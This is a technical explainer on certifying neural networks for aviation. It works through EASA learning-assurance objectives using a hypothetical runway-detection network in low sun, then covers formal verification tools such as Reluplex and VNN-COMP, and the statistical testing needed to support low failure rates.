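| Implementation | Conversion changes the answers | IMP-01 to IMP-12 | Comparison with the trained model; tests on the target hardware |

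Another objective, CM-01, requires configuration management for the data sets and the tools that transformed them, with version numbers and controlled changes, as for source code.

The objectives are brief. Under DM-07, for example, the applicant must verify the data throughout data management so that the data requirements are addressed. EASA suggests ways to comply, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use. Two applicants can therefore meet DM-07 with analyses of very different depth, and an assessor has to judge the method as well as its result.

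EASA began turning this guidance into regulation with a proposal in November 2025, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications that responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. These are the same two levels as in the 2024 paper. A new issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment, widens the technical scope to include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human user present.

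### A runway in low sun

Suppose a manufacturer wants to equip a light aircraft with a camera and a network that finds the runway during the approach. In its hazard analysis, the manufacturer identifies glare as a likely reason for the network to miss or misplace the runway. It might then require the network to mark the runway correctly in at least 98% of frames taken in daylight between 3 km and 300 m from the runway. It should also require 98% among the frames in which the sun is ahead and less than 10 degrees above the horizon. If such frames make up 1% of the total, missing the runway in half of them lowers the overall result by only half a percentage point, so the network could still meet the general requirement.

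The next record is the operational design domain. EASA distinguishes the network's domain from the whole system's. Pilots may land this aircraft with the sun anywhere above the horizon, while the network's domain might include only sun angles of 3 degrees or more. The system then needs a way to detect when the sun is lower and leave the task to the pilot. In exceptional cases the network's domain may be wider than the system's, because training on somewhat worse conditions can improve performance within the required range.

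For this network, the domain would include the height and direction of the sun, the distance to the runway, whether the surface is wet, and camera properties such as blur from vibration. Dependencies between these parameters also matter, because a wet runway reflects a low sun. Under DA-07, experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. If the list includes only "daylight" and no sun angle, an assessor knows that low sun was not carried over from the hazard analysis to the data.

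Some requirements only emerge during development. The team may discover that it can't reach 98% without a hood over the lens. The hood is then a derived requirement, and under DA-08 and DA-09 the team must pass it back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. They might notice that in a crosswind the nose points away from the runway, so a camera whose view is narrowed by the hood could lose sight of the runway.

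### Gaps in 48,000 images

The team films 80 approaches of one minute each at ten frames per second, which gives 48,000 images. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Six bands of sun height, eight sectors of sun direction, five bands of distance and two surface states give 6 × 8 × 5 × 2 = 480 boxes, with an average of 100 images in each.

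The average number of images per box does not show whether a particular box is empty. If the team filmed every approach at one airfield in central Europe where aircraft land towards the north, the sun was never low and ahead, and every box for that condition is empty. EASA lists collecting data from a single source among the causes of data error. The count also becomes less useful as the conditions are described in more detail. Adding two parameters with five bands each would raise the number of boxes to 12,000 and leave an average of four images per box.

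A data set can be representative, meaning that its examples follow the right distribution, without being complete. Pilots seldom land in low sun, so a representative set has few images of it, but a complete set needs enough to train and test the network. The team can collect extra low-sun images as long as it reports the results for each condition separately and doesn't present the mixture as ordinary traffic.

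For simple parameters such as time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. Images are harder, since nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. EASA describes a method that compresses the data to two or three dimensions and plots them, so that a person can look for clusters and gaps. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, found that teams have to assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that this usually takes extensive expert work. EASA also wants applicants to set their selection requirements before they choose a method, to reduce the risk of confirmation bias and after-the-fact justification.

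Teams can fill some gaps in the data artificially. Mirroring an image moves the sun from left to right, but it can't add glare to a runway filmed at noon. A simulator might add glare realistically if it models reflections accurately. EASA ideally wants real test data, with synthetic data where appropriate. It makes an exception for networks that imitate another model, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which imitate a table, because a high-fidelity model can supply all of their test data.

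### Labels that teach the wrong answer

Suppose labellers must mark "no runway" when they can't see the runway's edges. Glare hides the edges, so they mark many low-sun images that way, and the network learns to report no runway in glare. The same people label the test images under the same rules, so the network's wrong answers match the labels and it gets a high score. Adding more images labelled this way would only strengthen the fault.

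The team could avoid this by calculating where the runway is in each image from the aircraft's recorded position and the runway's surveyed position. An assessor can find the problem by reading the labelling rules and looking at a sample of low-sun images. EASA expects the applicant to write and review the labelling rules. If another company does the labelling, the applicant must set the quality the supplier has to achieve.

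Cleaning the data can do similar damage. An engineer who sorts images by brightness may delete the low-sun ones as outliers, and EASA mentions the removal of "presupposed outliers" as a source of error. Scaling can also make the runway harder to see. A common method converts each value X to a number between 0 and 1:

```
X' = (X − X_min) / (X_max − X_min)
```

Suppose the team applies this scaling to each image separately. Asphalt has a brightness of 200, the painted markings 240, and the darkest point 0. If the brightest point in an ordinary image is 400, the markings differ from the asphalt by 40/400 = 0.10 after scaling. If the sun is in the image and the maximum is 4,000, scaling reduces the difference to 40/4,000 = 0.01, even though the camera recorded the same contrast in both images.

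Under DM-07, the applicant should be able to trace each data set back to its source and repeat every operation on the way, so an assessor can ask to see a low-sun image before and after processing. The same scaling has to run in the aircraft, so SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard treats the models and the data processing they need as one "machine learning constituent" for assurance.

### Eighty approaches, not 48,000

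DM-06 calls for the same three-way split as AMLAS, into sets that EASA calls training, validation and test data. Suppose the team randomly assigns 60% of the frames to training and 20% to each of the other sets. The chance that none of the ten frames within half a second of a test frame is in the training set is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the network can do well on the test by memorizing the approaches it trained on.

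EASA wants the test data for safety-related applications to share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are different data points, so the random split could meet this requirement literally and still put nearly identical frames in the training and test sets. Assigning each approach as a whole to one set prevents this. The training set then has 48 approaches, and the other two have 16 each. The 9,600 test frames come from only 16 landings, possibly at an airfield that is also in the training data. If the manufacturer claims that the network works at other airfields, some of those should appear only in the test data.

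### Setting the criteria before training

LM-02 requires the applicant to record its choices before training starts, including the type of model, the learning algorithm, and how to set the initial weights. The record must also state the expected performance on all three data sets and acceptable levels for robustness and stability. An assessor can compare the date of this record with the dates of the training runs. If the team lowered the target for low sun from 98% to 95% after seeing the results, the version history should show the change.

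The record must also explain how the loss function relates to the performance that matters. Suppose the loss is the average distance between the runway's true position and the network's estimate. One network is always off by 1 m, while another is exactly right in 98% of frames and off by 50 m in the other 2%. Both have an average error of 1 m and therefore the same training loss, but the second could send the aircraft onto the grass.

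Under LM-03, an applicant who wants credit for the training software as evidence has to qualify it. LM-04 requires quantifiable bounds on how much worse the network may perform on new data, which is a question about testing. Under LM-05, the applicant documents the result of training, including curves of the loss and the errors. If the error keeps falling on the training data but rises on the validation data, the network has begun to memorise its examples.

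A good result may also be luck. Suppose the team trains the same model five times from different random starting weights, and four of the networks find the runway in 98% of low-sun frames while the fifth finds it in only 90%. The team may choose one of the four, but the training process doesn't reliably produce a safe network. LM-07 calls for evidence that training is reproducible, and LM-11 calls for an analysis of how much the result depends on factors such as the starting weights and small changes in the data.

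### Checking the checks

The applicant first uses the test data under LM-09. The applicant also tests the model against its requirements, with disturbances such as sensor noise, in bad weather, and on inputs from outside the domain. EASA warns that if the model fails and the team changes the data or the training, the team may need a new independent test set, for the same reason as after the 20 repaired errors.

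EASA then adds a step called "verification of verification", in which the applicant confirms that the earlier checks were adequate. This is the nearest replacement for structural coverage, which measures which lines of code the tests executed. Here the applicant checks which parts of the operational design domain the tests reached.

For the model's performance, LM-16 suggests covering all pairs of parameters. The four runway parameters have 480 combinations of values but only 156 pairs, such as "sun below 5 degrees, wet surface". Covering the pairs takes much less data, but a hazard may arise only when three conditions occur together. A test set could cover every pair and still omit a low sun ahead over a wet runway, because the pairs in that combination could appear in three other cases: a low sun ahead over a dry runway, a low sun behind over a wet one, and a high sun ahead over a wet one.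 DM-08 is broader and calls for the test data to cover the whole domain with the "necessary" completeness, which leaves the applicant to justify what is necessary. Since the hazard analysis already pointed to glare, the safest course is to make the three-way combination a separate test requirement.

The remaining objectives cover putting the model into the aircraft. IMP-06 requires evidence that converting the model has not harmed its properties, and DA-10 requires the applicant to verify each requirement on the component, including the one about low sun.

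### Deriving the domain from data

All of this depends on an operational design domain, which people usually write down at the start. Experts can easily give the range of sun heights, but they find it much harder to say how weather, light and surface interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the domain from recorded conditions instead.

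A simple approach would be to draw the smallest convex shape around all the data points, but this can include conditions that never occur together. Their method places a small hill of "affinity" over each recorded condition. The hill has a height of 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. With a single parameter x, the affinity from point i and the combined affinity are:

```
α_i(x) = exp( −(x − x_i)² / (2σ_i²) )
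α(x)   = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))
```

A condition belongs to the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. Suppose the team has recorded approaches with the sun at 10 and 14 degrees, σ is 2 degrees for both, and the threshold is 0.5. At 12 degrees, each hill contributes 0.61 and the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85, so 12 degrees is inside the domain. At 4 degrees, the combined affinity is about 0.01, so 4 degrees is outside.

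The method can also exclude conditions that the team has ruled out. Suppose the camera failed at 7 degrees, where the affinity is 0.33, and the team allows at most 0.1 at excluded points. The algorithm narrows the hill that contributes most to the affinity there, the one at 10 degrees, until the affinity is within the limit. If it halves σ² each time, it needs two rounds, and the affinity at 7 degrees drops to about 0.01. The domain still includes 12 degrees but no longer includes 8 degrees.

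The full method sets the threshold using a separate set of valid conditions and a documented limit on how many of them the domain may wrongly exclude. The same data always give the same domain, regardless of their order, which helps an assessor repeat the calculation. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial benchmarks and a real aviation case.

A domain calculated from the data covers only the conditions the team recorded, and the aircraft may encounter others. If the team never filmed with a low sun ahead, the calculated domain omits that condition, and checking the data for completeness against that domain won't reveal the gap. The method is most useful when the team compares its result with a domain that experts wrote independently. Any condition that appears only in the experts' version requires either more data or a restriction on use.

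An assessor of the runway network needs to know whether the inputs include low sun. The paper's test of whether two domains are "similar" can't show this, because it compares the outputs they produce. In one of its examples, a triangular set of number pairs counts as similar to a line from 0 to 2, since adding the numbers in each pair also gives results from 0 to 2.

### Why the records are not enough

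Good records can show that the team looked for low-sun images, found them, labelled them correctly and kept the test approaches separate, but not what the network learnt from those images. If every low-sun image in the collection contains a runway, the network could score perfectly on them by reporting a runway whenever there is glare. Every box in the domain may still be full, because nobody thought of "runway present" as a parameter. Someone would find the fault only by examining the network or testing it on an image such as a glittering river with no runway nearby.

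With the faulty labelling rule, by contrast, the network scored high because the test data contained the same mistake, and somebody had to read the rules to find it. Evidence about the process and evidence about the finished network therefore reveal different faults.

Of the two main aviation authorities, EASA begins with general objectives, while the FAA begins with particular applications and works out what evidence each one needs, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Collins Aerospace was an early applicant, with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its first submission to the FAA described the network and its operational design domain, the data and training procedure, and test results for the trained model. Even under the FAA's approach, the applicant had to explain how it made the network.

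The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also combines the two. They describe a process whose objectives depend on the severity of a failure, but they also call the approach performance-based, with thresholds for acceptable error. In their view, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For the runway network, that judgement depends on both the 98% score in low sun and the labelling rules behind it.

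## Can it be proved that the network keeps its constraints?

A set of 10,000 test encounters leaves out almost everything the collision-avoidance networks could meet, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously. A proof can cover every encounter in a stated range. To look for one, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and a program tries to establish this statement about the network N:

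```
for every x in X:  N(x) is in Y
```

In the head-on constraint, X is a five-dimensional box bounded by the ranges for distance, the two angles and the two speeds. Y contains every combination of five scores in which COC's score is not the lowest. Once the network's weights are fixed, the constraint is either true or false. Most programs search X for a counterexample, an input whose output lies outside Y. If they show that none exists, they have proved the constraint.

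### A proof by hand

The following network has one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

```
y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)
```

The constraint is that y never exceeds 1. Testing x = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives y = 1, 0 and 1, which satisfies the constraint but doesn't rule out y exceeding 1 between those inputs.

Bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output also lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, is at most 2. That bound isn't tight enough to prove the constraint. The calculation adds the first unit's largest value, which occurs at x = 1, to the second unit's largest value, which occurs at x = 0, and no single x produces both.

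Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. In the upper half, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1. The sum is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the constraint. This method is called branch and bound. The program computes a bound and, if it is too loose, divides the problem and tries again on each part.

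Better bounds can save the split. When a unit's sum s may be anything from a negative number l to a positive number u, a straight line lies above the ReLU over that whole range:

```
ReLU(s) ≤ u × (s − l) / (u − l)
```

Here l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the first outputs at most x and the second at most 1 − x. These bounds add up to 1. Unlike the plain ranges, the lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x.

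In larger networks even the lines leave some slack. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, work through a network with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. One of its units receives the sum

```
ReLU(a + b) + 3 × ReLU(a − b)
```

Plain ranges give an upper bound of 8 and straight lines give 7, but the true maximum is 6. A program can prove that the output never exceeds 6 by treating the two states of the first ReLU as separate cases. If a + b is negative or zero, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 3 × 2 = 6. If a + b is positive, the first term is exactly a + b, and adding the straight-line bound for the second gives 2.5a − 0.5b + 3, which is also at most 6.

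### Every ReLU as an either/or

Some solvers start from the cases themselves. Once a solver has chosen whether each ReLU is active or inactive, the network is an ordinary linear formula. The small network has four cases:

| 2x − 1 | 1 − 2x | y | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 0 | No |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | 2x − 1 | Only if x > 1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | 1 − 2x | Only if x < 0 |
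| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | No |

Both exceptions lie outside the permitted range of x, so no counterexample exists. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs instead represent the same choice by giving each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1.

*Reluplex* includes a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that the time any known exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Good solvers avoid checking most of the cases in practice, but nobody can promise a manufacturer that its constraint will be easy to check.

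### Sound and complete tools

A verification tool is sound if the constraint holds whenever the tool reports a proof. It is complete if it always reaches an answer and every violation it reports is real. Plain range propagation is sound but incomplete. On the small network, it gives only the bound "at most 2", which doesn't establish whether the constraint holds.

For an assessor, unsoundness is a much worse defect than failing to decide a constraint. The manufacturer can see when a constraint is undecided and use another tool or rely on other evidence, but a false proof looks exactly like a real one. False proofs can come from programming mistakes or from rounding, since most tools calculate with limited precision and the aircraft's computer may round differently from the tool.

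### Ten constraints in 2017

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* introduced a solver that handled 300. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then corrects the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting it five times, and it often had to split only about 10% of the units.

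The Stanford team that built the solver tested ten constraints on the 45 collision-avoidance networks. Some of the constraints apply to all the networks and some to only one.

| Constraint | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant and much slower intruder, COC's score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar encounters, COC never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
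| 3. The head-on constraint | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| 4. A second constraint against COC with an intruder directly ahead | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories within one region | 1 each | Proved on all | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Not given |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", only COC or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

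Across all 171 questions, the solver produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and left five questions unresolved. The ones it resolved took about ten days of computing in total.

The two violated constraints had different explanations. In constraint 8, the network departed from the table it was meant to imitate. There had already been signs of this in simulations, and the team planned to fix it by retraining. In constraint 2, the team concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the constraint. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can make COC the worst choice even when the intruder is far away. An assessor who sees only a final list of proved constraints can't tell how many the manufacturer dropped or rewrote, so the list needs a history, as the test results do.

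The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. In a separate experiment, the team tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory in five encounters. For one encounter, the solver took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when each could vary by 0.1.

### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. Each question consists of a network, a constraint and a time limit. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the collision-avoidance questions, some of which had originally taken days. Other benchmarks show the variety of networks and constraints:

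| Benchmark | Weights and biases | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state within stated bounds |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The ten constraints from 2017 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction and stays in an expected range |
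| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of one brightness step in every pixel value |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 of about 3,370 questions in the main track (roughly 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which looked for counterexamples and then computed bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs. It competed on fewer benchmarks, which explains part of the gap, but splitting evidently accounts for many of the winner's proofs.

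The 94% depends on how the benchmarks were chosen and built, so it isn't a reliable estimate of a manufacturer's own chance of success. Proposers choose the constraints and time limits for their benchmarks, with the total time for each normally capped at six hours. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. Some proposers remove easy questions, which lowers the share, while others shrink a network until the tools can handle it. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The object detector in another benchmark is a much smaller version of a well-known one and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

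The proposer of one of the new benchmarks trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them easy to verify, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions. The verifier still ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. For the worst of the six networks, the share was 14%.

The competition also tests whether the tools are sound. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. Two benchmarks contain questions whose answers the proposers already know or counterexamples they have hidden. α,β-CROWN had one answer marked incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, though this count includes answers that lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and answered 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

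An assessor who accepts the verification tool's proofs is relying on software whose correctness is supported by testing, in this case a clean record over 3,000 questions. To reduce that reliance, the tool could write out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Training until the proof succeeds

Verification only finds the violation, and somebody still has to remove it. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, combine the two in a loop that ends only when the network has a proof:

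1. Train a network on the data.
2. Search for inputs that violate the constraint. If none exist, stop.
3. For each counterexample, keep the input and calculate the nearest output that satisfies the constraint.
4. Add the corrected example to the data, along with similar ones that also satisfy the constraint.
5. Start again with new random weights.

In their small example, the output must not be positive when the input is zero or negative, but the network outputs 10 for the input −3. The nearest permitted output is 0, so the pair (−3, 0) goes into the training data. Choosing the nearest output is meant to disturb the rest of what the network learns as little as possible.

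They tried the loop on a household robot. Its network takes 28 inputs, such as the distance to the closest person, and scores how suitable each of eight tasks would be. Human volunteers provided the scores in the training data. The first constraint required mopping to be the least suitable task whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. The volunteers' scores violated this constraint in about three quarters of the examples with a child that close. A network that reproduced their scores perfectly would have been unsafe by the designers' standard, no matter how careful the data collection was.

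The loop succeeded for all 15 combinations of network layout and training speed. It took 16 to 65 rounds, which lasted between 14 minutes and two and a half hours in total. The average error on the test data hardly changed, starting between 0.059 and 0.066 and ending between 0.061 and 0.067.

The second constraint was that mopping near a person must never score higher than mopping near an animal. Because this compares two situations, the researchers put two copies of the network into one formula. Some runs finished in two rounds, but the longest took 136 rounds and over 14 hours. The network from that run kept the constraint but became considerably worse at the task it was built for, with test error rising from 0.060 to 0.161.

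This loop removes one of the doubts about the 20 repaired errors. Each round searches the whole input range again, so a repair can't move the violation undetected to another place where the constraint applies. The loop doesn't check behaviour outside the constraint, and because every round starts from new random weights, all other tests must be repeated on the final network. Zavatteri and colleagues note that the networks are small, that the loop handles one constraint at a time, and that it can't yet handle constraints on how a system behaves over time. The loop should end with high probability if the network is large enough, but they give no maximum number of rounds.

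Other methods use the bounds during training. The training program reduces both the loss on each example and an upper limit on the loss over a small region around it. This makes later proofs easier but can lower accuracy. One of the six image classifiers mentioned above, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, had an ordinary accuracy of 57%. The verification tool could prove that the network was both correct and stable on 35% of the test images. With changes of only 2 steps, the figures were 84% and 66%.

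### "No pedestrian is missed"

For collision avoidance, engineers can write down X because each input has a physical meaning. For example, ρ = 1600 means that an intruder is 1,600 feet away. But a camera image of 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 brightness values, and engineers have no formula for identifying the combinations that show a pedestrian. If they did, the car could use it instead of a network.

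Researchers therefore usually prove robustness around single images, the kind of certificate that machine-learning research already uses. For a labelled image x and a small change in brightness ε, the statement is:

```
for every image x' in which no value differs from x by more than ε:
    the label of x' equals the correct label of x
```

This property, called local robustness, rules out a real type of fault, in which changes too small for a person to notice turn one label into another. But it covers only a very small region around each image. A pedestrian's dark coat might have a brightness of 40 and the wall behind her a brightness of 200. If she takes a small step and her outline moves by one pixel, some of the values along it change by 160. A proof for changes of up to 2 doesn't cover the new image, although any useful detector must recognise her in both. Glare on a runway causes changes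 of a similar size over much of the picture.

Some researchers instead describe changes in physical terms, such as camera movement in one VNN-COMP benchmark. This makes the constraint easier to interpret, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree.

A more ambitious approach adds a generator, a second network that turns a few numbers into an image, in front of the first network. In another benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four values for the surroundings and draws a vehicle at that distance. A further network then estimates the distance from the picture. The chain has only five inputs, so engineers can require the estimate to stay close to the requested distance throughout a given range. The proof covers only the pictures the generator can draw, so it omits low sun if the generator never learnt to draw it. If the estimate is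 wrong, the fault may lie in the estimator, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

With both approaches, the assessor must still judge whether the proved statement matches the safety constraint as written in words. AMLAS requires a justification for this step. For the head-on constraint, the assessor can compare the two in a few minutes and see that the proved statement omits half of the angle range. For a detector with proofs covering small regions around 200 photographs, the justification would have to show why those regions represent the streets where the car will drive, the same question that arises for test data.

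### From the network to the aircraft

Proving that the network satisfies its constraints does not guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart. A network that alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" satisfies the head-on constraint, because it never chooses COC, yet it barely changes the aircraft's course. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which the network's advisory changes the aircraft's motion and the motion changes the network's next input.

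To verify a closed loop, a program starts with a set of possible situations, calculates every output the network might give and where the aircraft could then be, and repeats this for each time step. Small errors in the bounds can grow quickly. For example, suppose an aircraft is taxiing between 1 and 2 metres to the right of the centre line, and the network removes three quarters of the offset every second. The true offset is between 0.25 and 0.5 metres after one second, and at most 0.125 metres after two. A program that tracks only ranges records a first correction of between 0.75 and 1.5 metres, but not which correction belongs to which offset. Its calculated range for the aircraft's position therefore runs from 0.5 metres left to 1.25 metres right of the line after one second, and from about 1.4 metres left to 1.6 metres right after two.

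Better tools track these relations, as the straight lines did in the first example. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have used such tools to prove that simplified versions of the collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart. In the horizontal version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so the proof doesn't cover encounters between aircraft flying at different speeds. They also cite a comparison of several methods for this task, which concluded that no existing tool is both complete and able to scale.

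A closed-loop proof also needs a description of everything outside the network: how soon the aircraft begins to turn, how accurately its sensors measure the intruder, and what the intruder may do. The controller benchmarks in VNN-COMP simplify this by building the motion into the network. In one, a second small network simulates the flight of a drone. The result then applies to the simulated drone, and someone has to show separately that the real drone flies the same way.

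### What partial proofs remove

A narrow proof can still be very useful to a certifier. Because the head-on constraint was proved on 42 networks, no fault in their weights, whatever its cause, can make them choose COC anywhere in the stated range. Tests can't give that assurance. According to *Reluplex*, an earlier certification method for the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which is too few to establish that a continuous network has no faulty region.

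Engineers can set some useful constraints without knowing the right answer. For example, nobody can write a formula for the remaining life of an aircraft bearing, but engineers can require that a network's estimate not rise when a measurement of wear gets worse. Collins Aerospace proposed constraints of this kind for VNN-COMP, within 5% to 20% of selected measurements. They rule out one kind of dangerous mistake, but every estimate could still be too high by the same amount.

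Partial results also help to direct the remaining work. When a tool runs out of time on a large region, engineers can divide it and try again. This may leave them with proofs for most of the pieces, a few counterexamples to correct and some small undecided pieces. Extra tests are most useful in the undecided pieces, and verification can also identify where a correction table should override the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe related methods that work backwards from an unsafe output to the inputs that could cause it, or prove that at least a certain share of the input range is safe. That share measures the size of the region, so even if 99% is proved safe, aircraft may spend much of their time in the other 1%.

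Many requirements for perception aren't statements about every input. The runway network must succeed in at least 98% of low-sun frames, so it may fail in up to 2% of them. Whether it meets that figure depends on how often each kind of frame occurs in service, and the manufacturer has to estimate the rate from a sample of flights.

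## How much testing does a claimed failure rate need?

The runway network's weights stay fixed in flight, so it gets a given frame right every time or wrong every time. Its failures are random only because the flight determines by chance which frames the camera records. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes ordinary software the same way, with the program's surroundings supplying its inputs at random. The failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs that the program gets wrong. Nobody can list those inputs for a camera, so the manufacturer has to estimate the probability from a sample.

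### Counting clean tests

The simplest case is a test without any failures. Suppose a collision-avoidance unit fails with probability p on each demand, meaning each occasion on which it has to act. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the manufacturer needs so many tests that a unit as bad as p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. With α standing for that 5%:

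```
(1 − p)^n ≤ α
n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)
n ≈ 3 / p      for α = 0.05 and small p
```

For p = 10⁻³, the second line gives 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the manufacturer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The same reasoning works for a rate per hour, with hours of operation in place of tests.

| Claimed limit | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
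| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 34 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

The 95% means that a unit at the limit would pass at most one in 20 such test campaigns. It is not the probability that this unit is good enough, which also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

A manufacturer can allow for failures by testing more. If it accepts one failure, it needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same claim, but it has to choose this plan before testing starts. If it runs 2,995 tests and continues to 4,740 only after seeing a single failure, it has two chances to pass, and its real confidence is about 92%.

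For the runway network, 149 low-sun frames without an error would be enough to claim an error rate below 2%. But a good network that errs in 1% of such frames would fail that test almost four times out of five. A test of 1,000 frames that allows up to 12 errors gives the assessor the same confidence, and the good network would pass it about four times out of five. Both tests assume that the frames are independent, but neighbouring frames from the same approach are not.

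### One failure in a billion hours

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes about 300,000 hours of testing. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,300 hours a year would accumulate that in less than a year. For a claim of 10⁻⁹, a thousand such aircraft would need about 900 years, but the authority wants the evidence before any of them carry passengers.

Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure when the failure probability is at a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1,141,550 years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

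The requirement can be reasonable even though it is hard to test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each system adds to that risk.

They put the limits of testing in a form that is easy to remember. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

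```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Anyone who claims much more than this is relying on a prior belief about the program and has to justify that belief with other evidence.

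Some of that evidence might come from faults already corrected, because reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which a program fails as its developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli apply one to a program whose failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input over six stages of debugging. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight at ten inputs per second. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of real-time testing, because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first and the rest rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

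Most growth models also assume that a fix removes one fault and adds none, or they average out the occasional setback. Retraining a network can add faults elsewhere, so a smooth trend across earlier versions is a poor guide to the next version. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

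### Faster tests, different doubts

These times assume that a test takes as long as real operation. Simulation can shorten testing for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight needs 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second.

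Collision avoidance is closer to the favourable case. Suppose an aircraft has one dangerous encounter per 100 flight hours. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then becomes 10⁻⁷ per encounter, and supporting it takes 30 million encounters without a failure. A computer that simulates 100 encounters per second would finish them in three and a half days. The earlier certification method simulated 1.5 million encounters. If none had failed, they would support a limit of two failures per million encounters.

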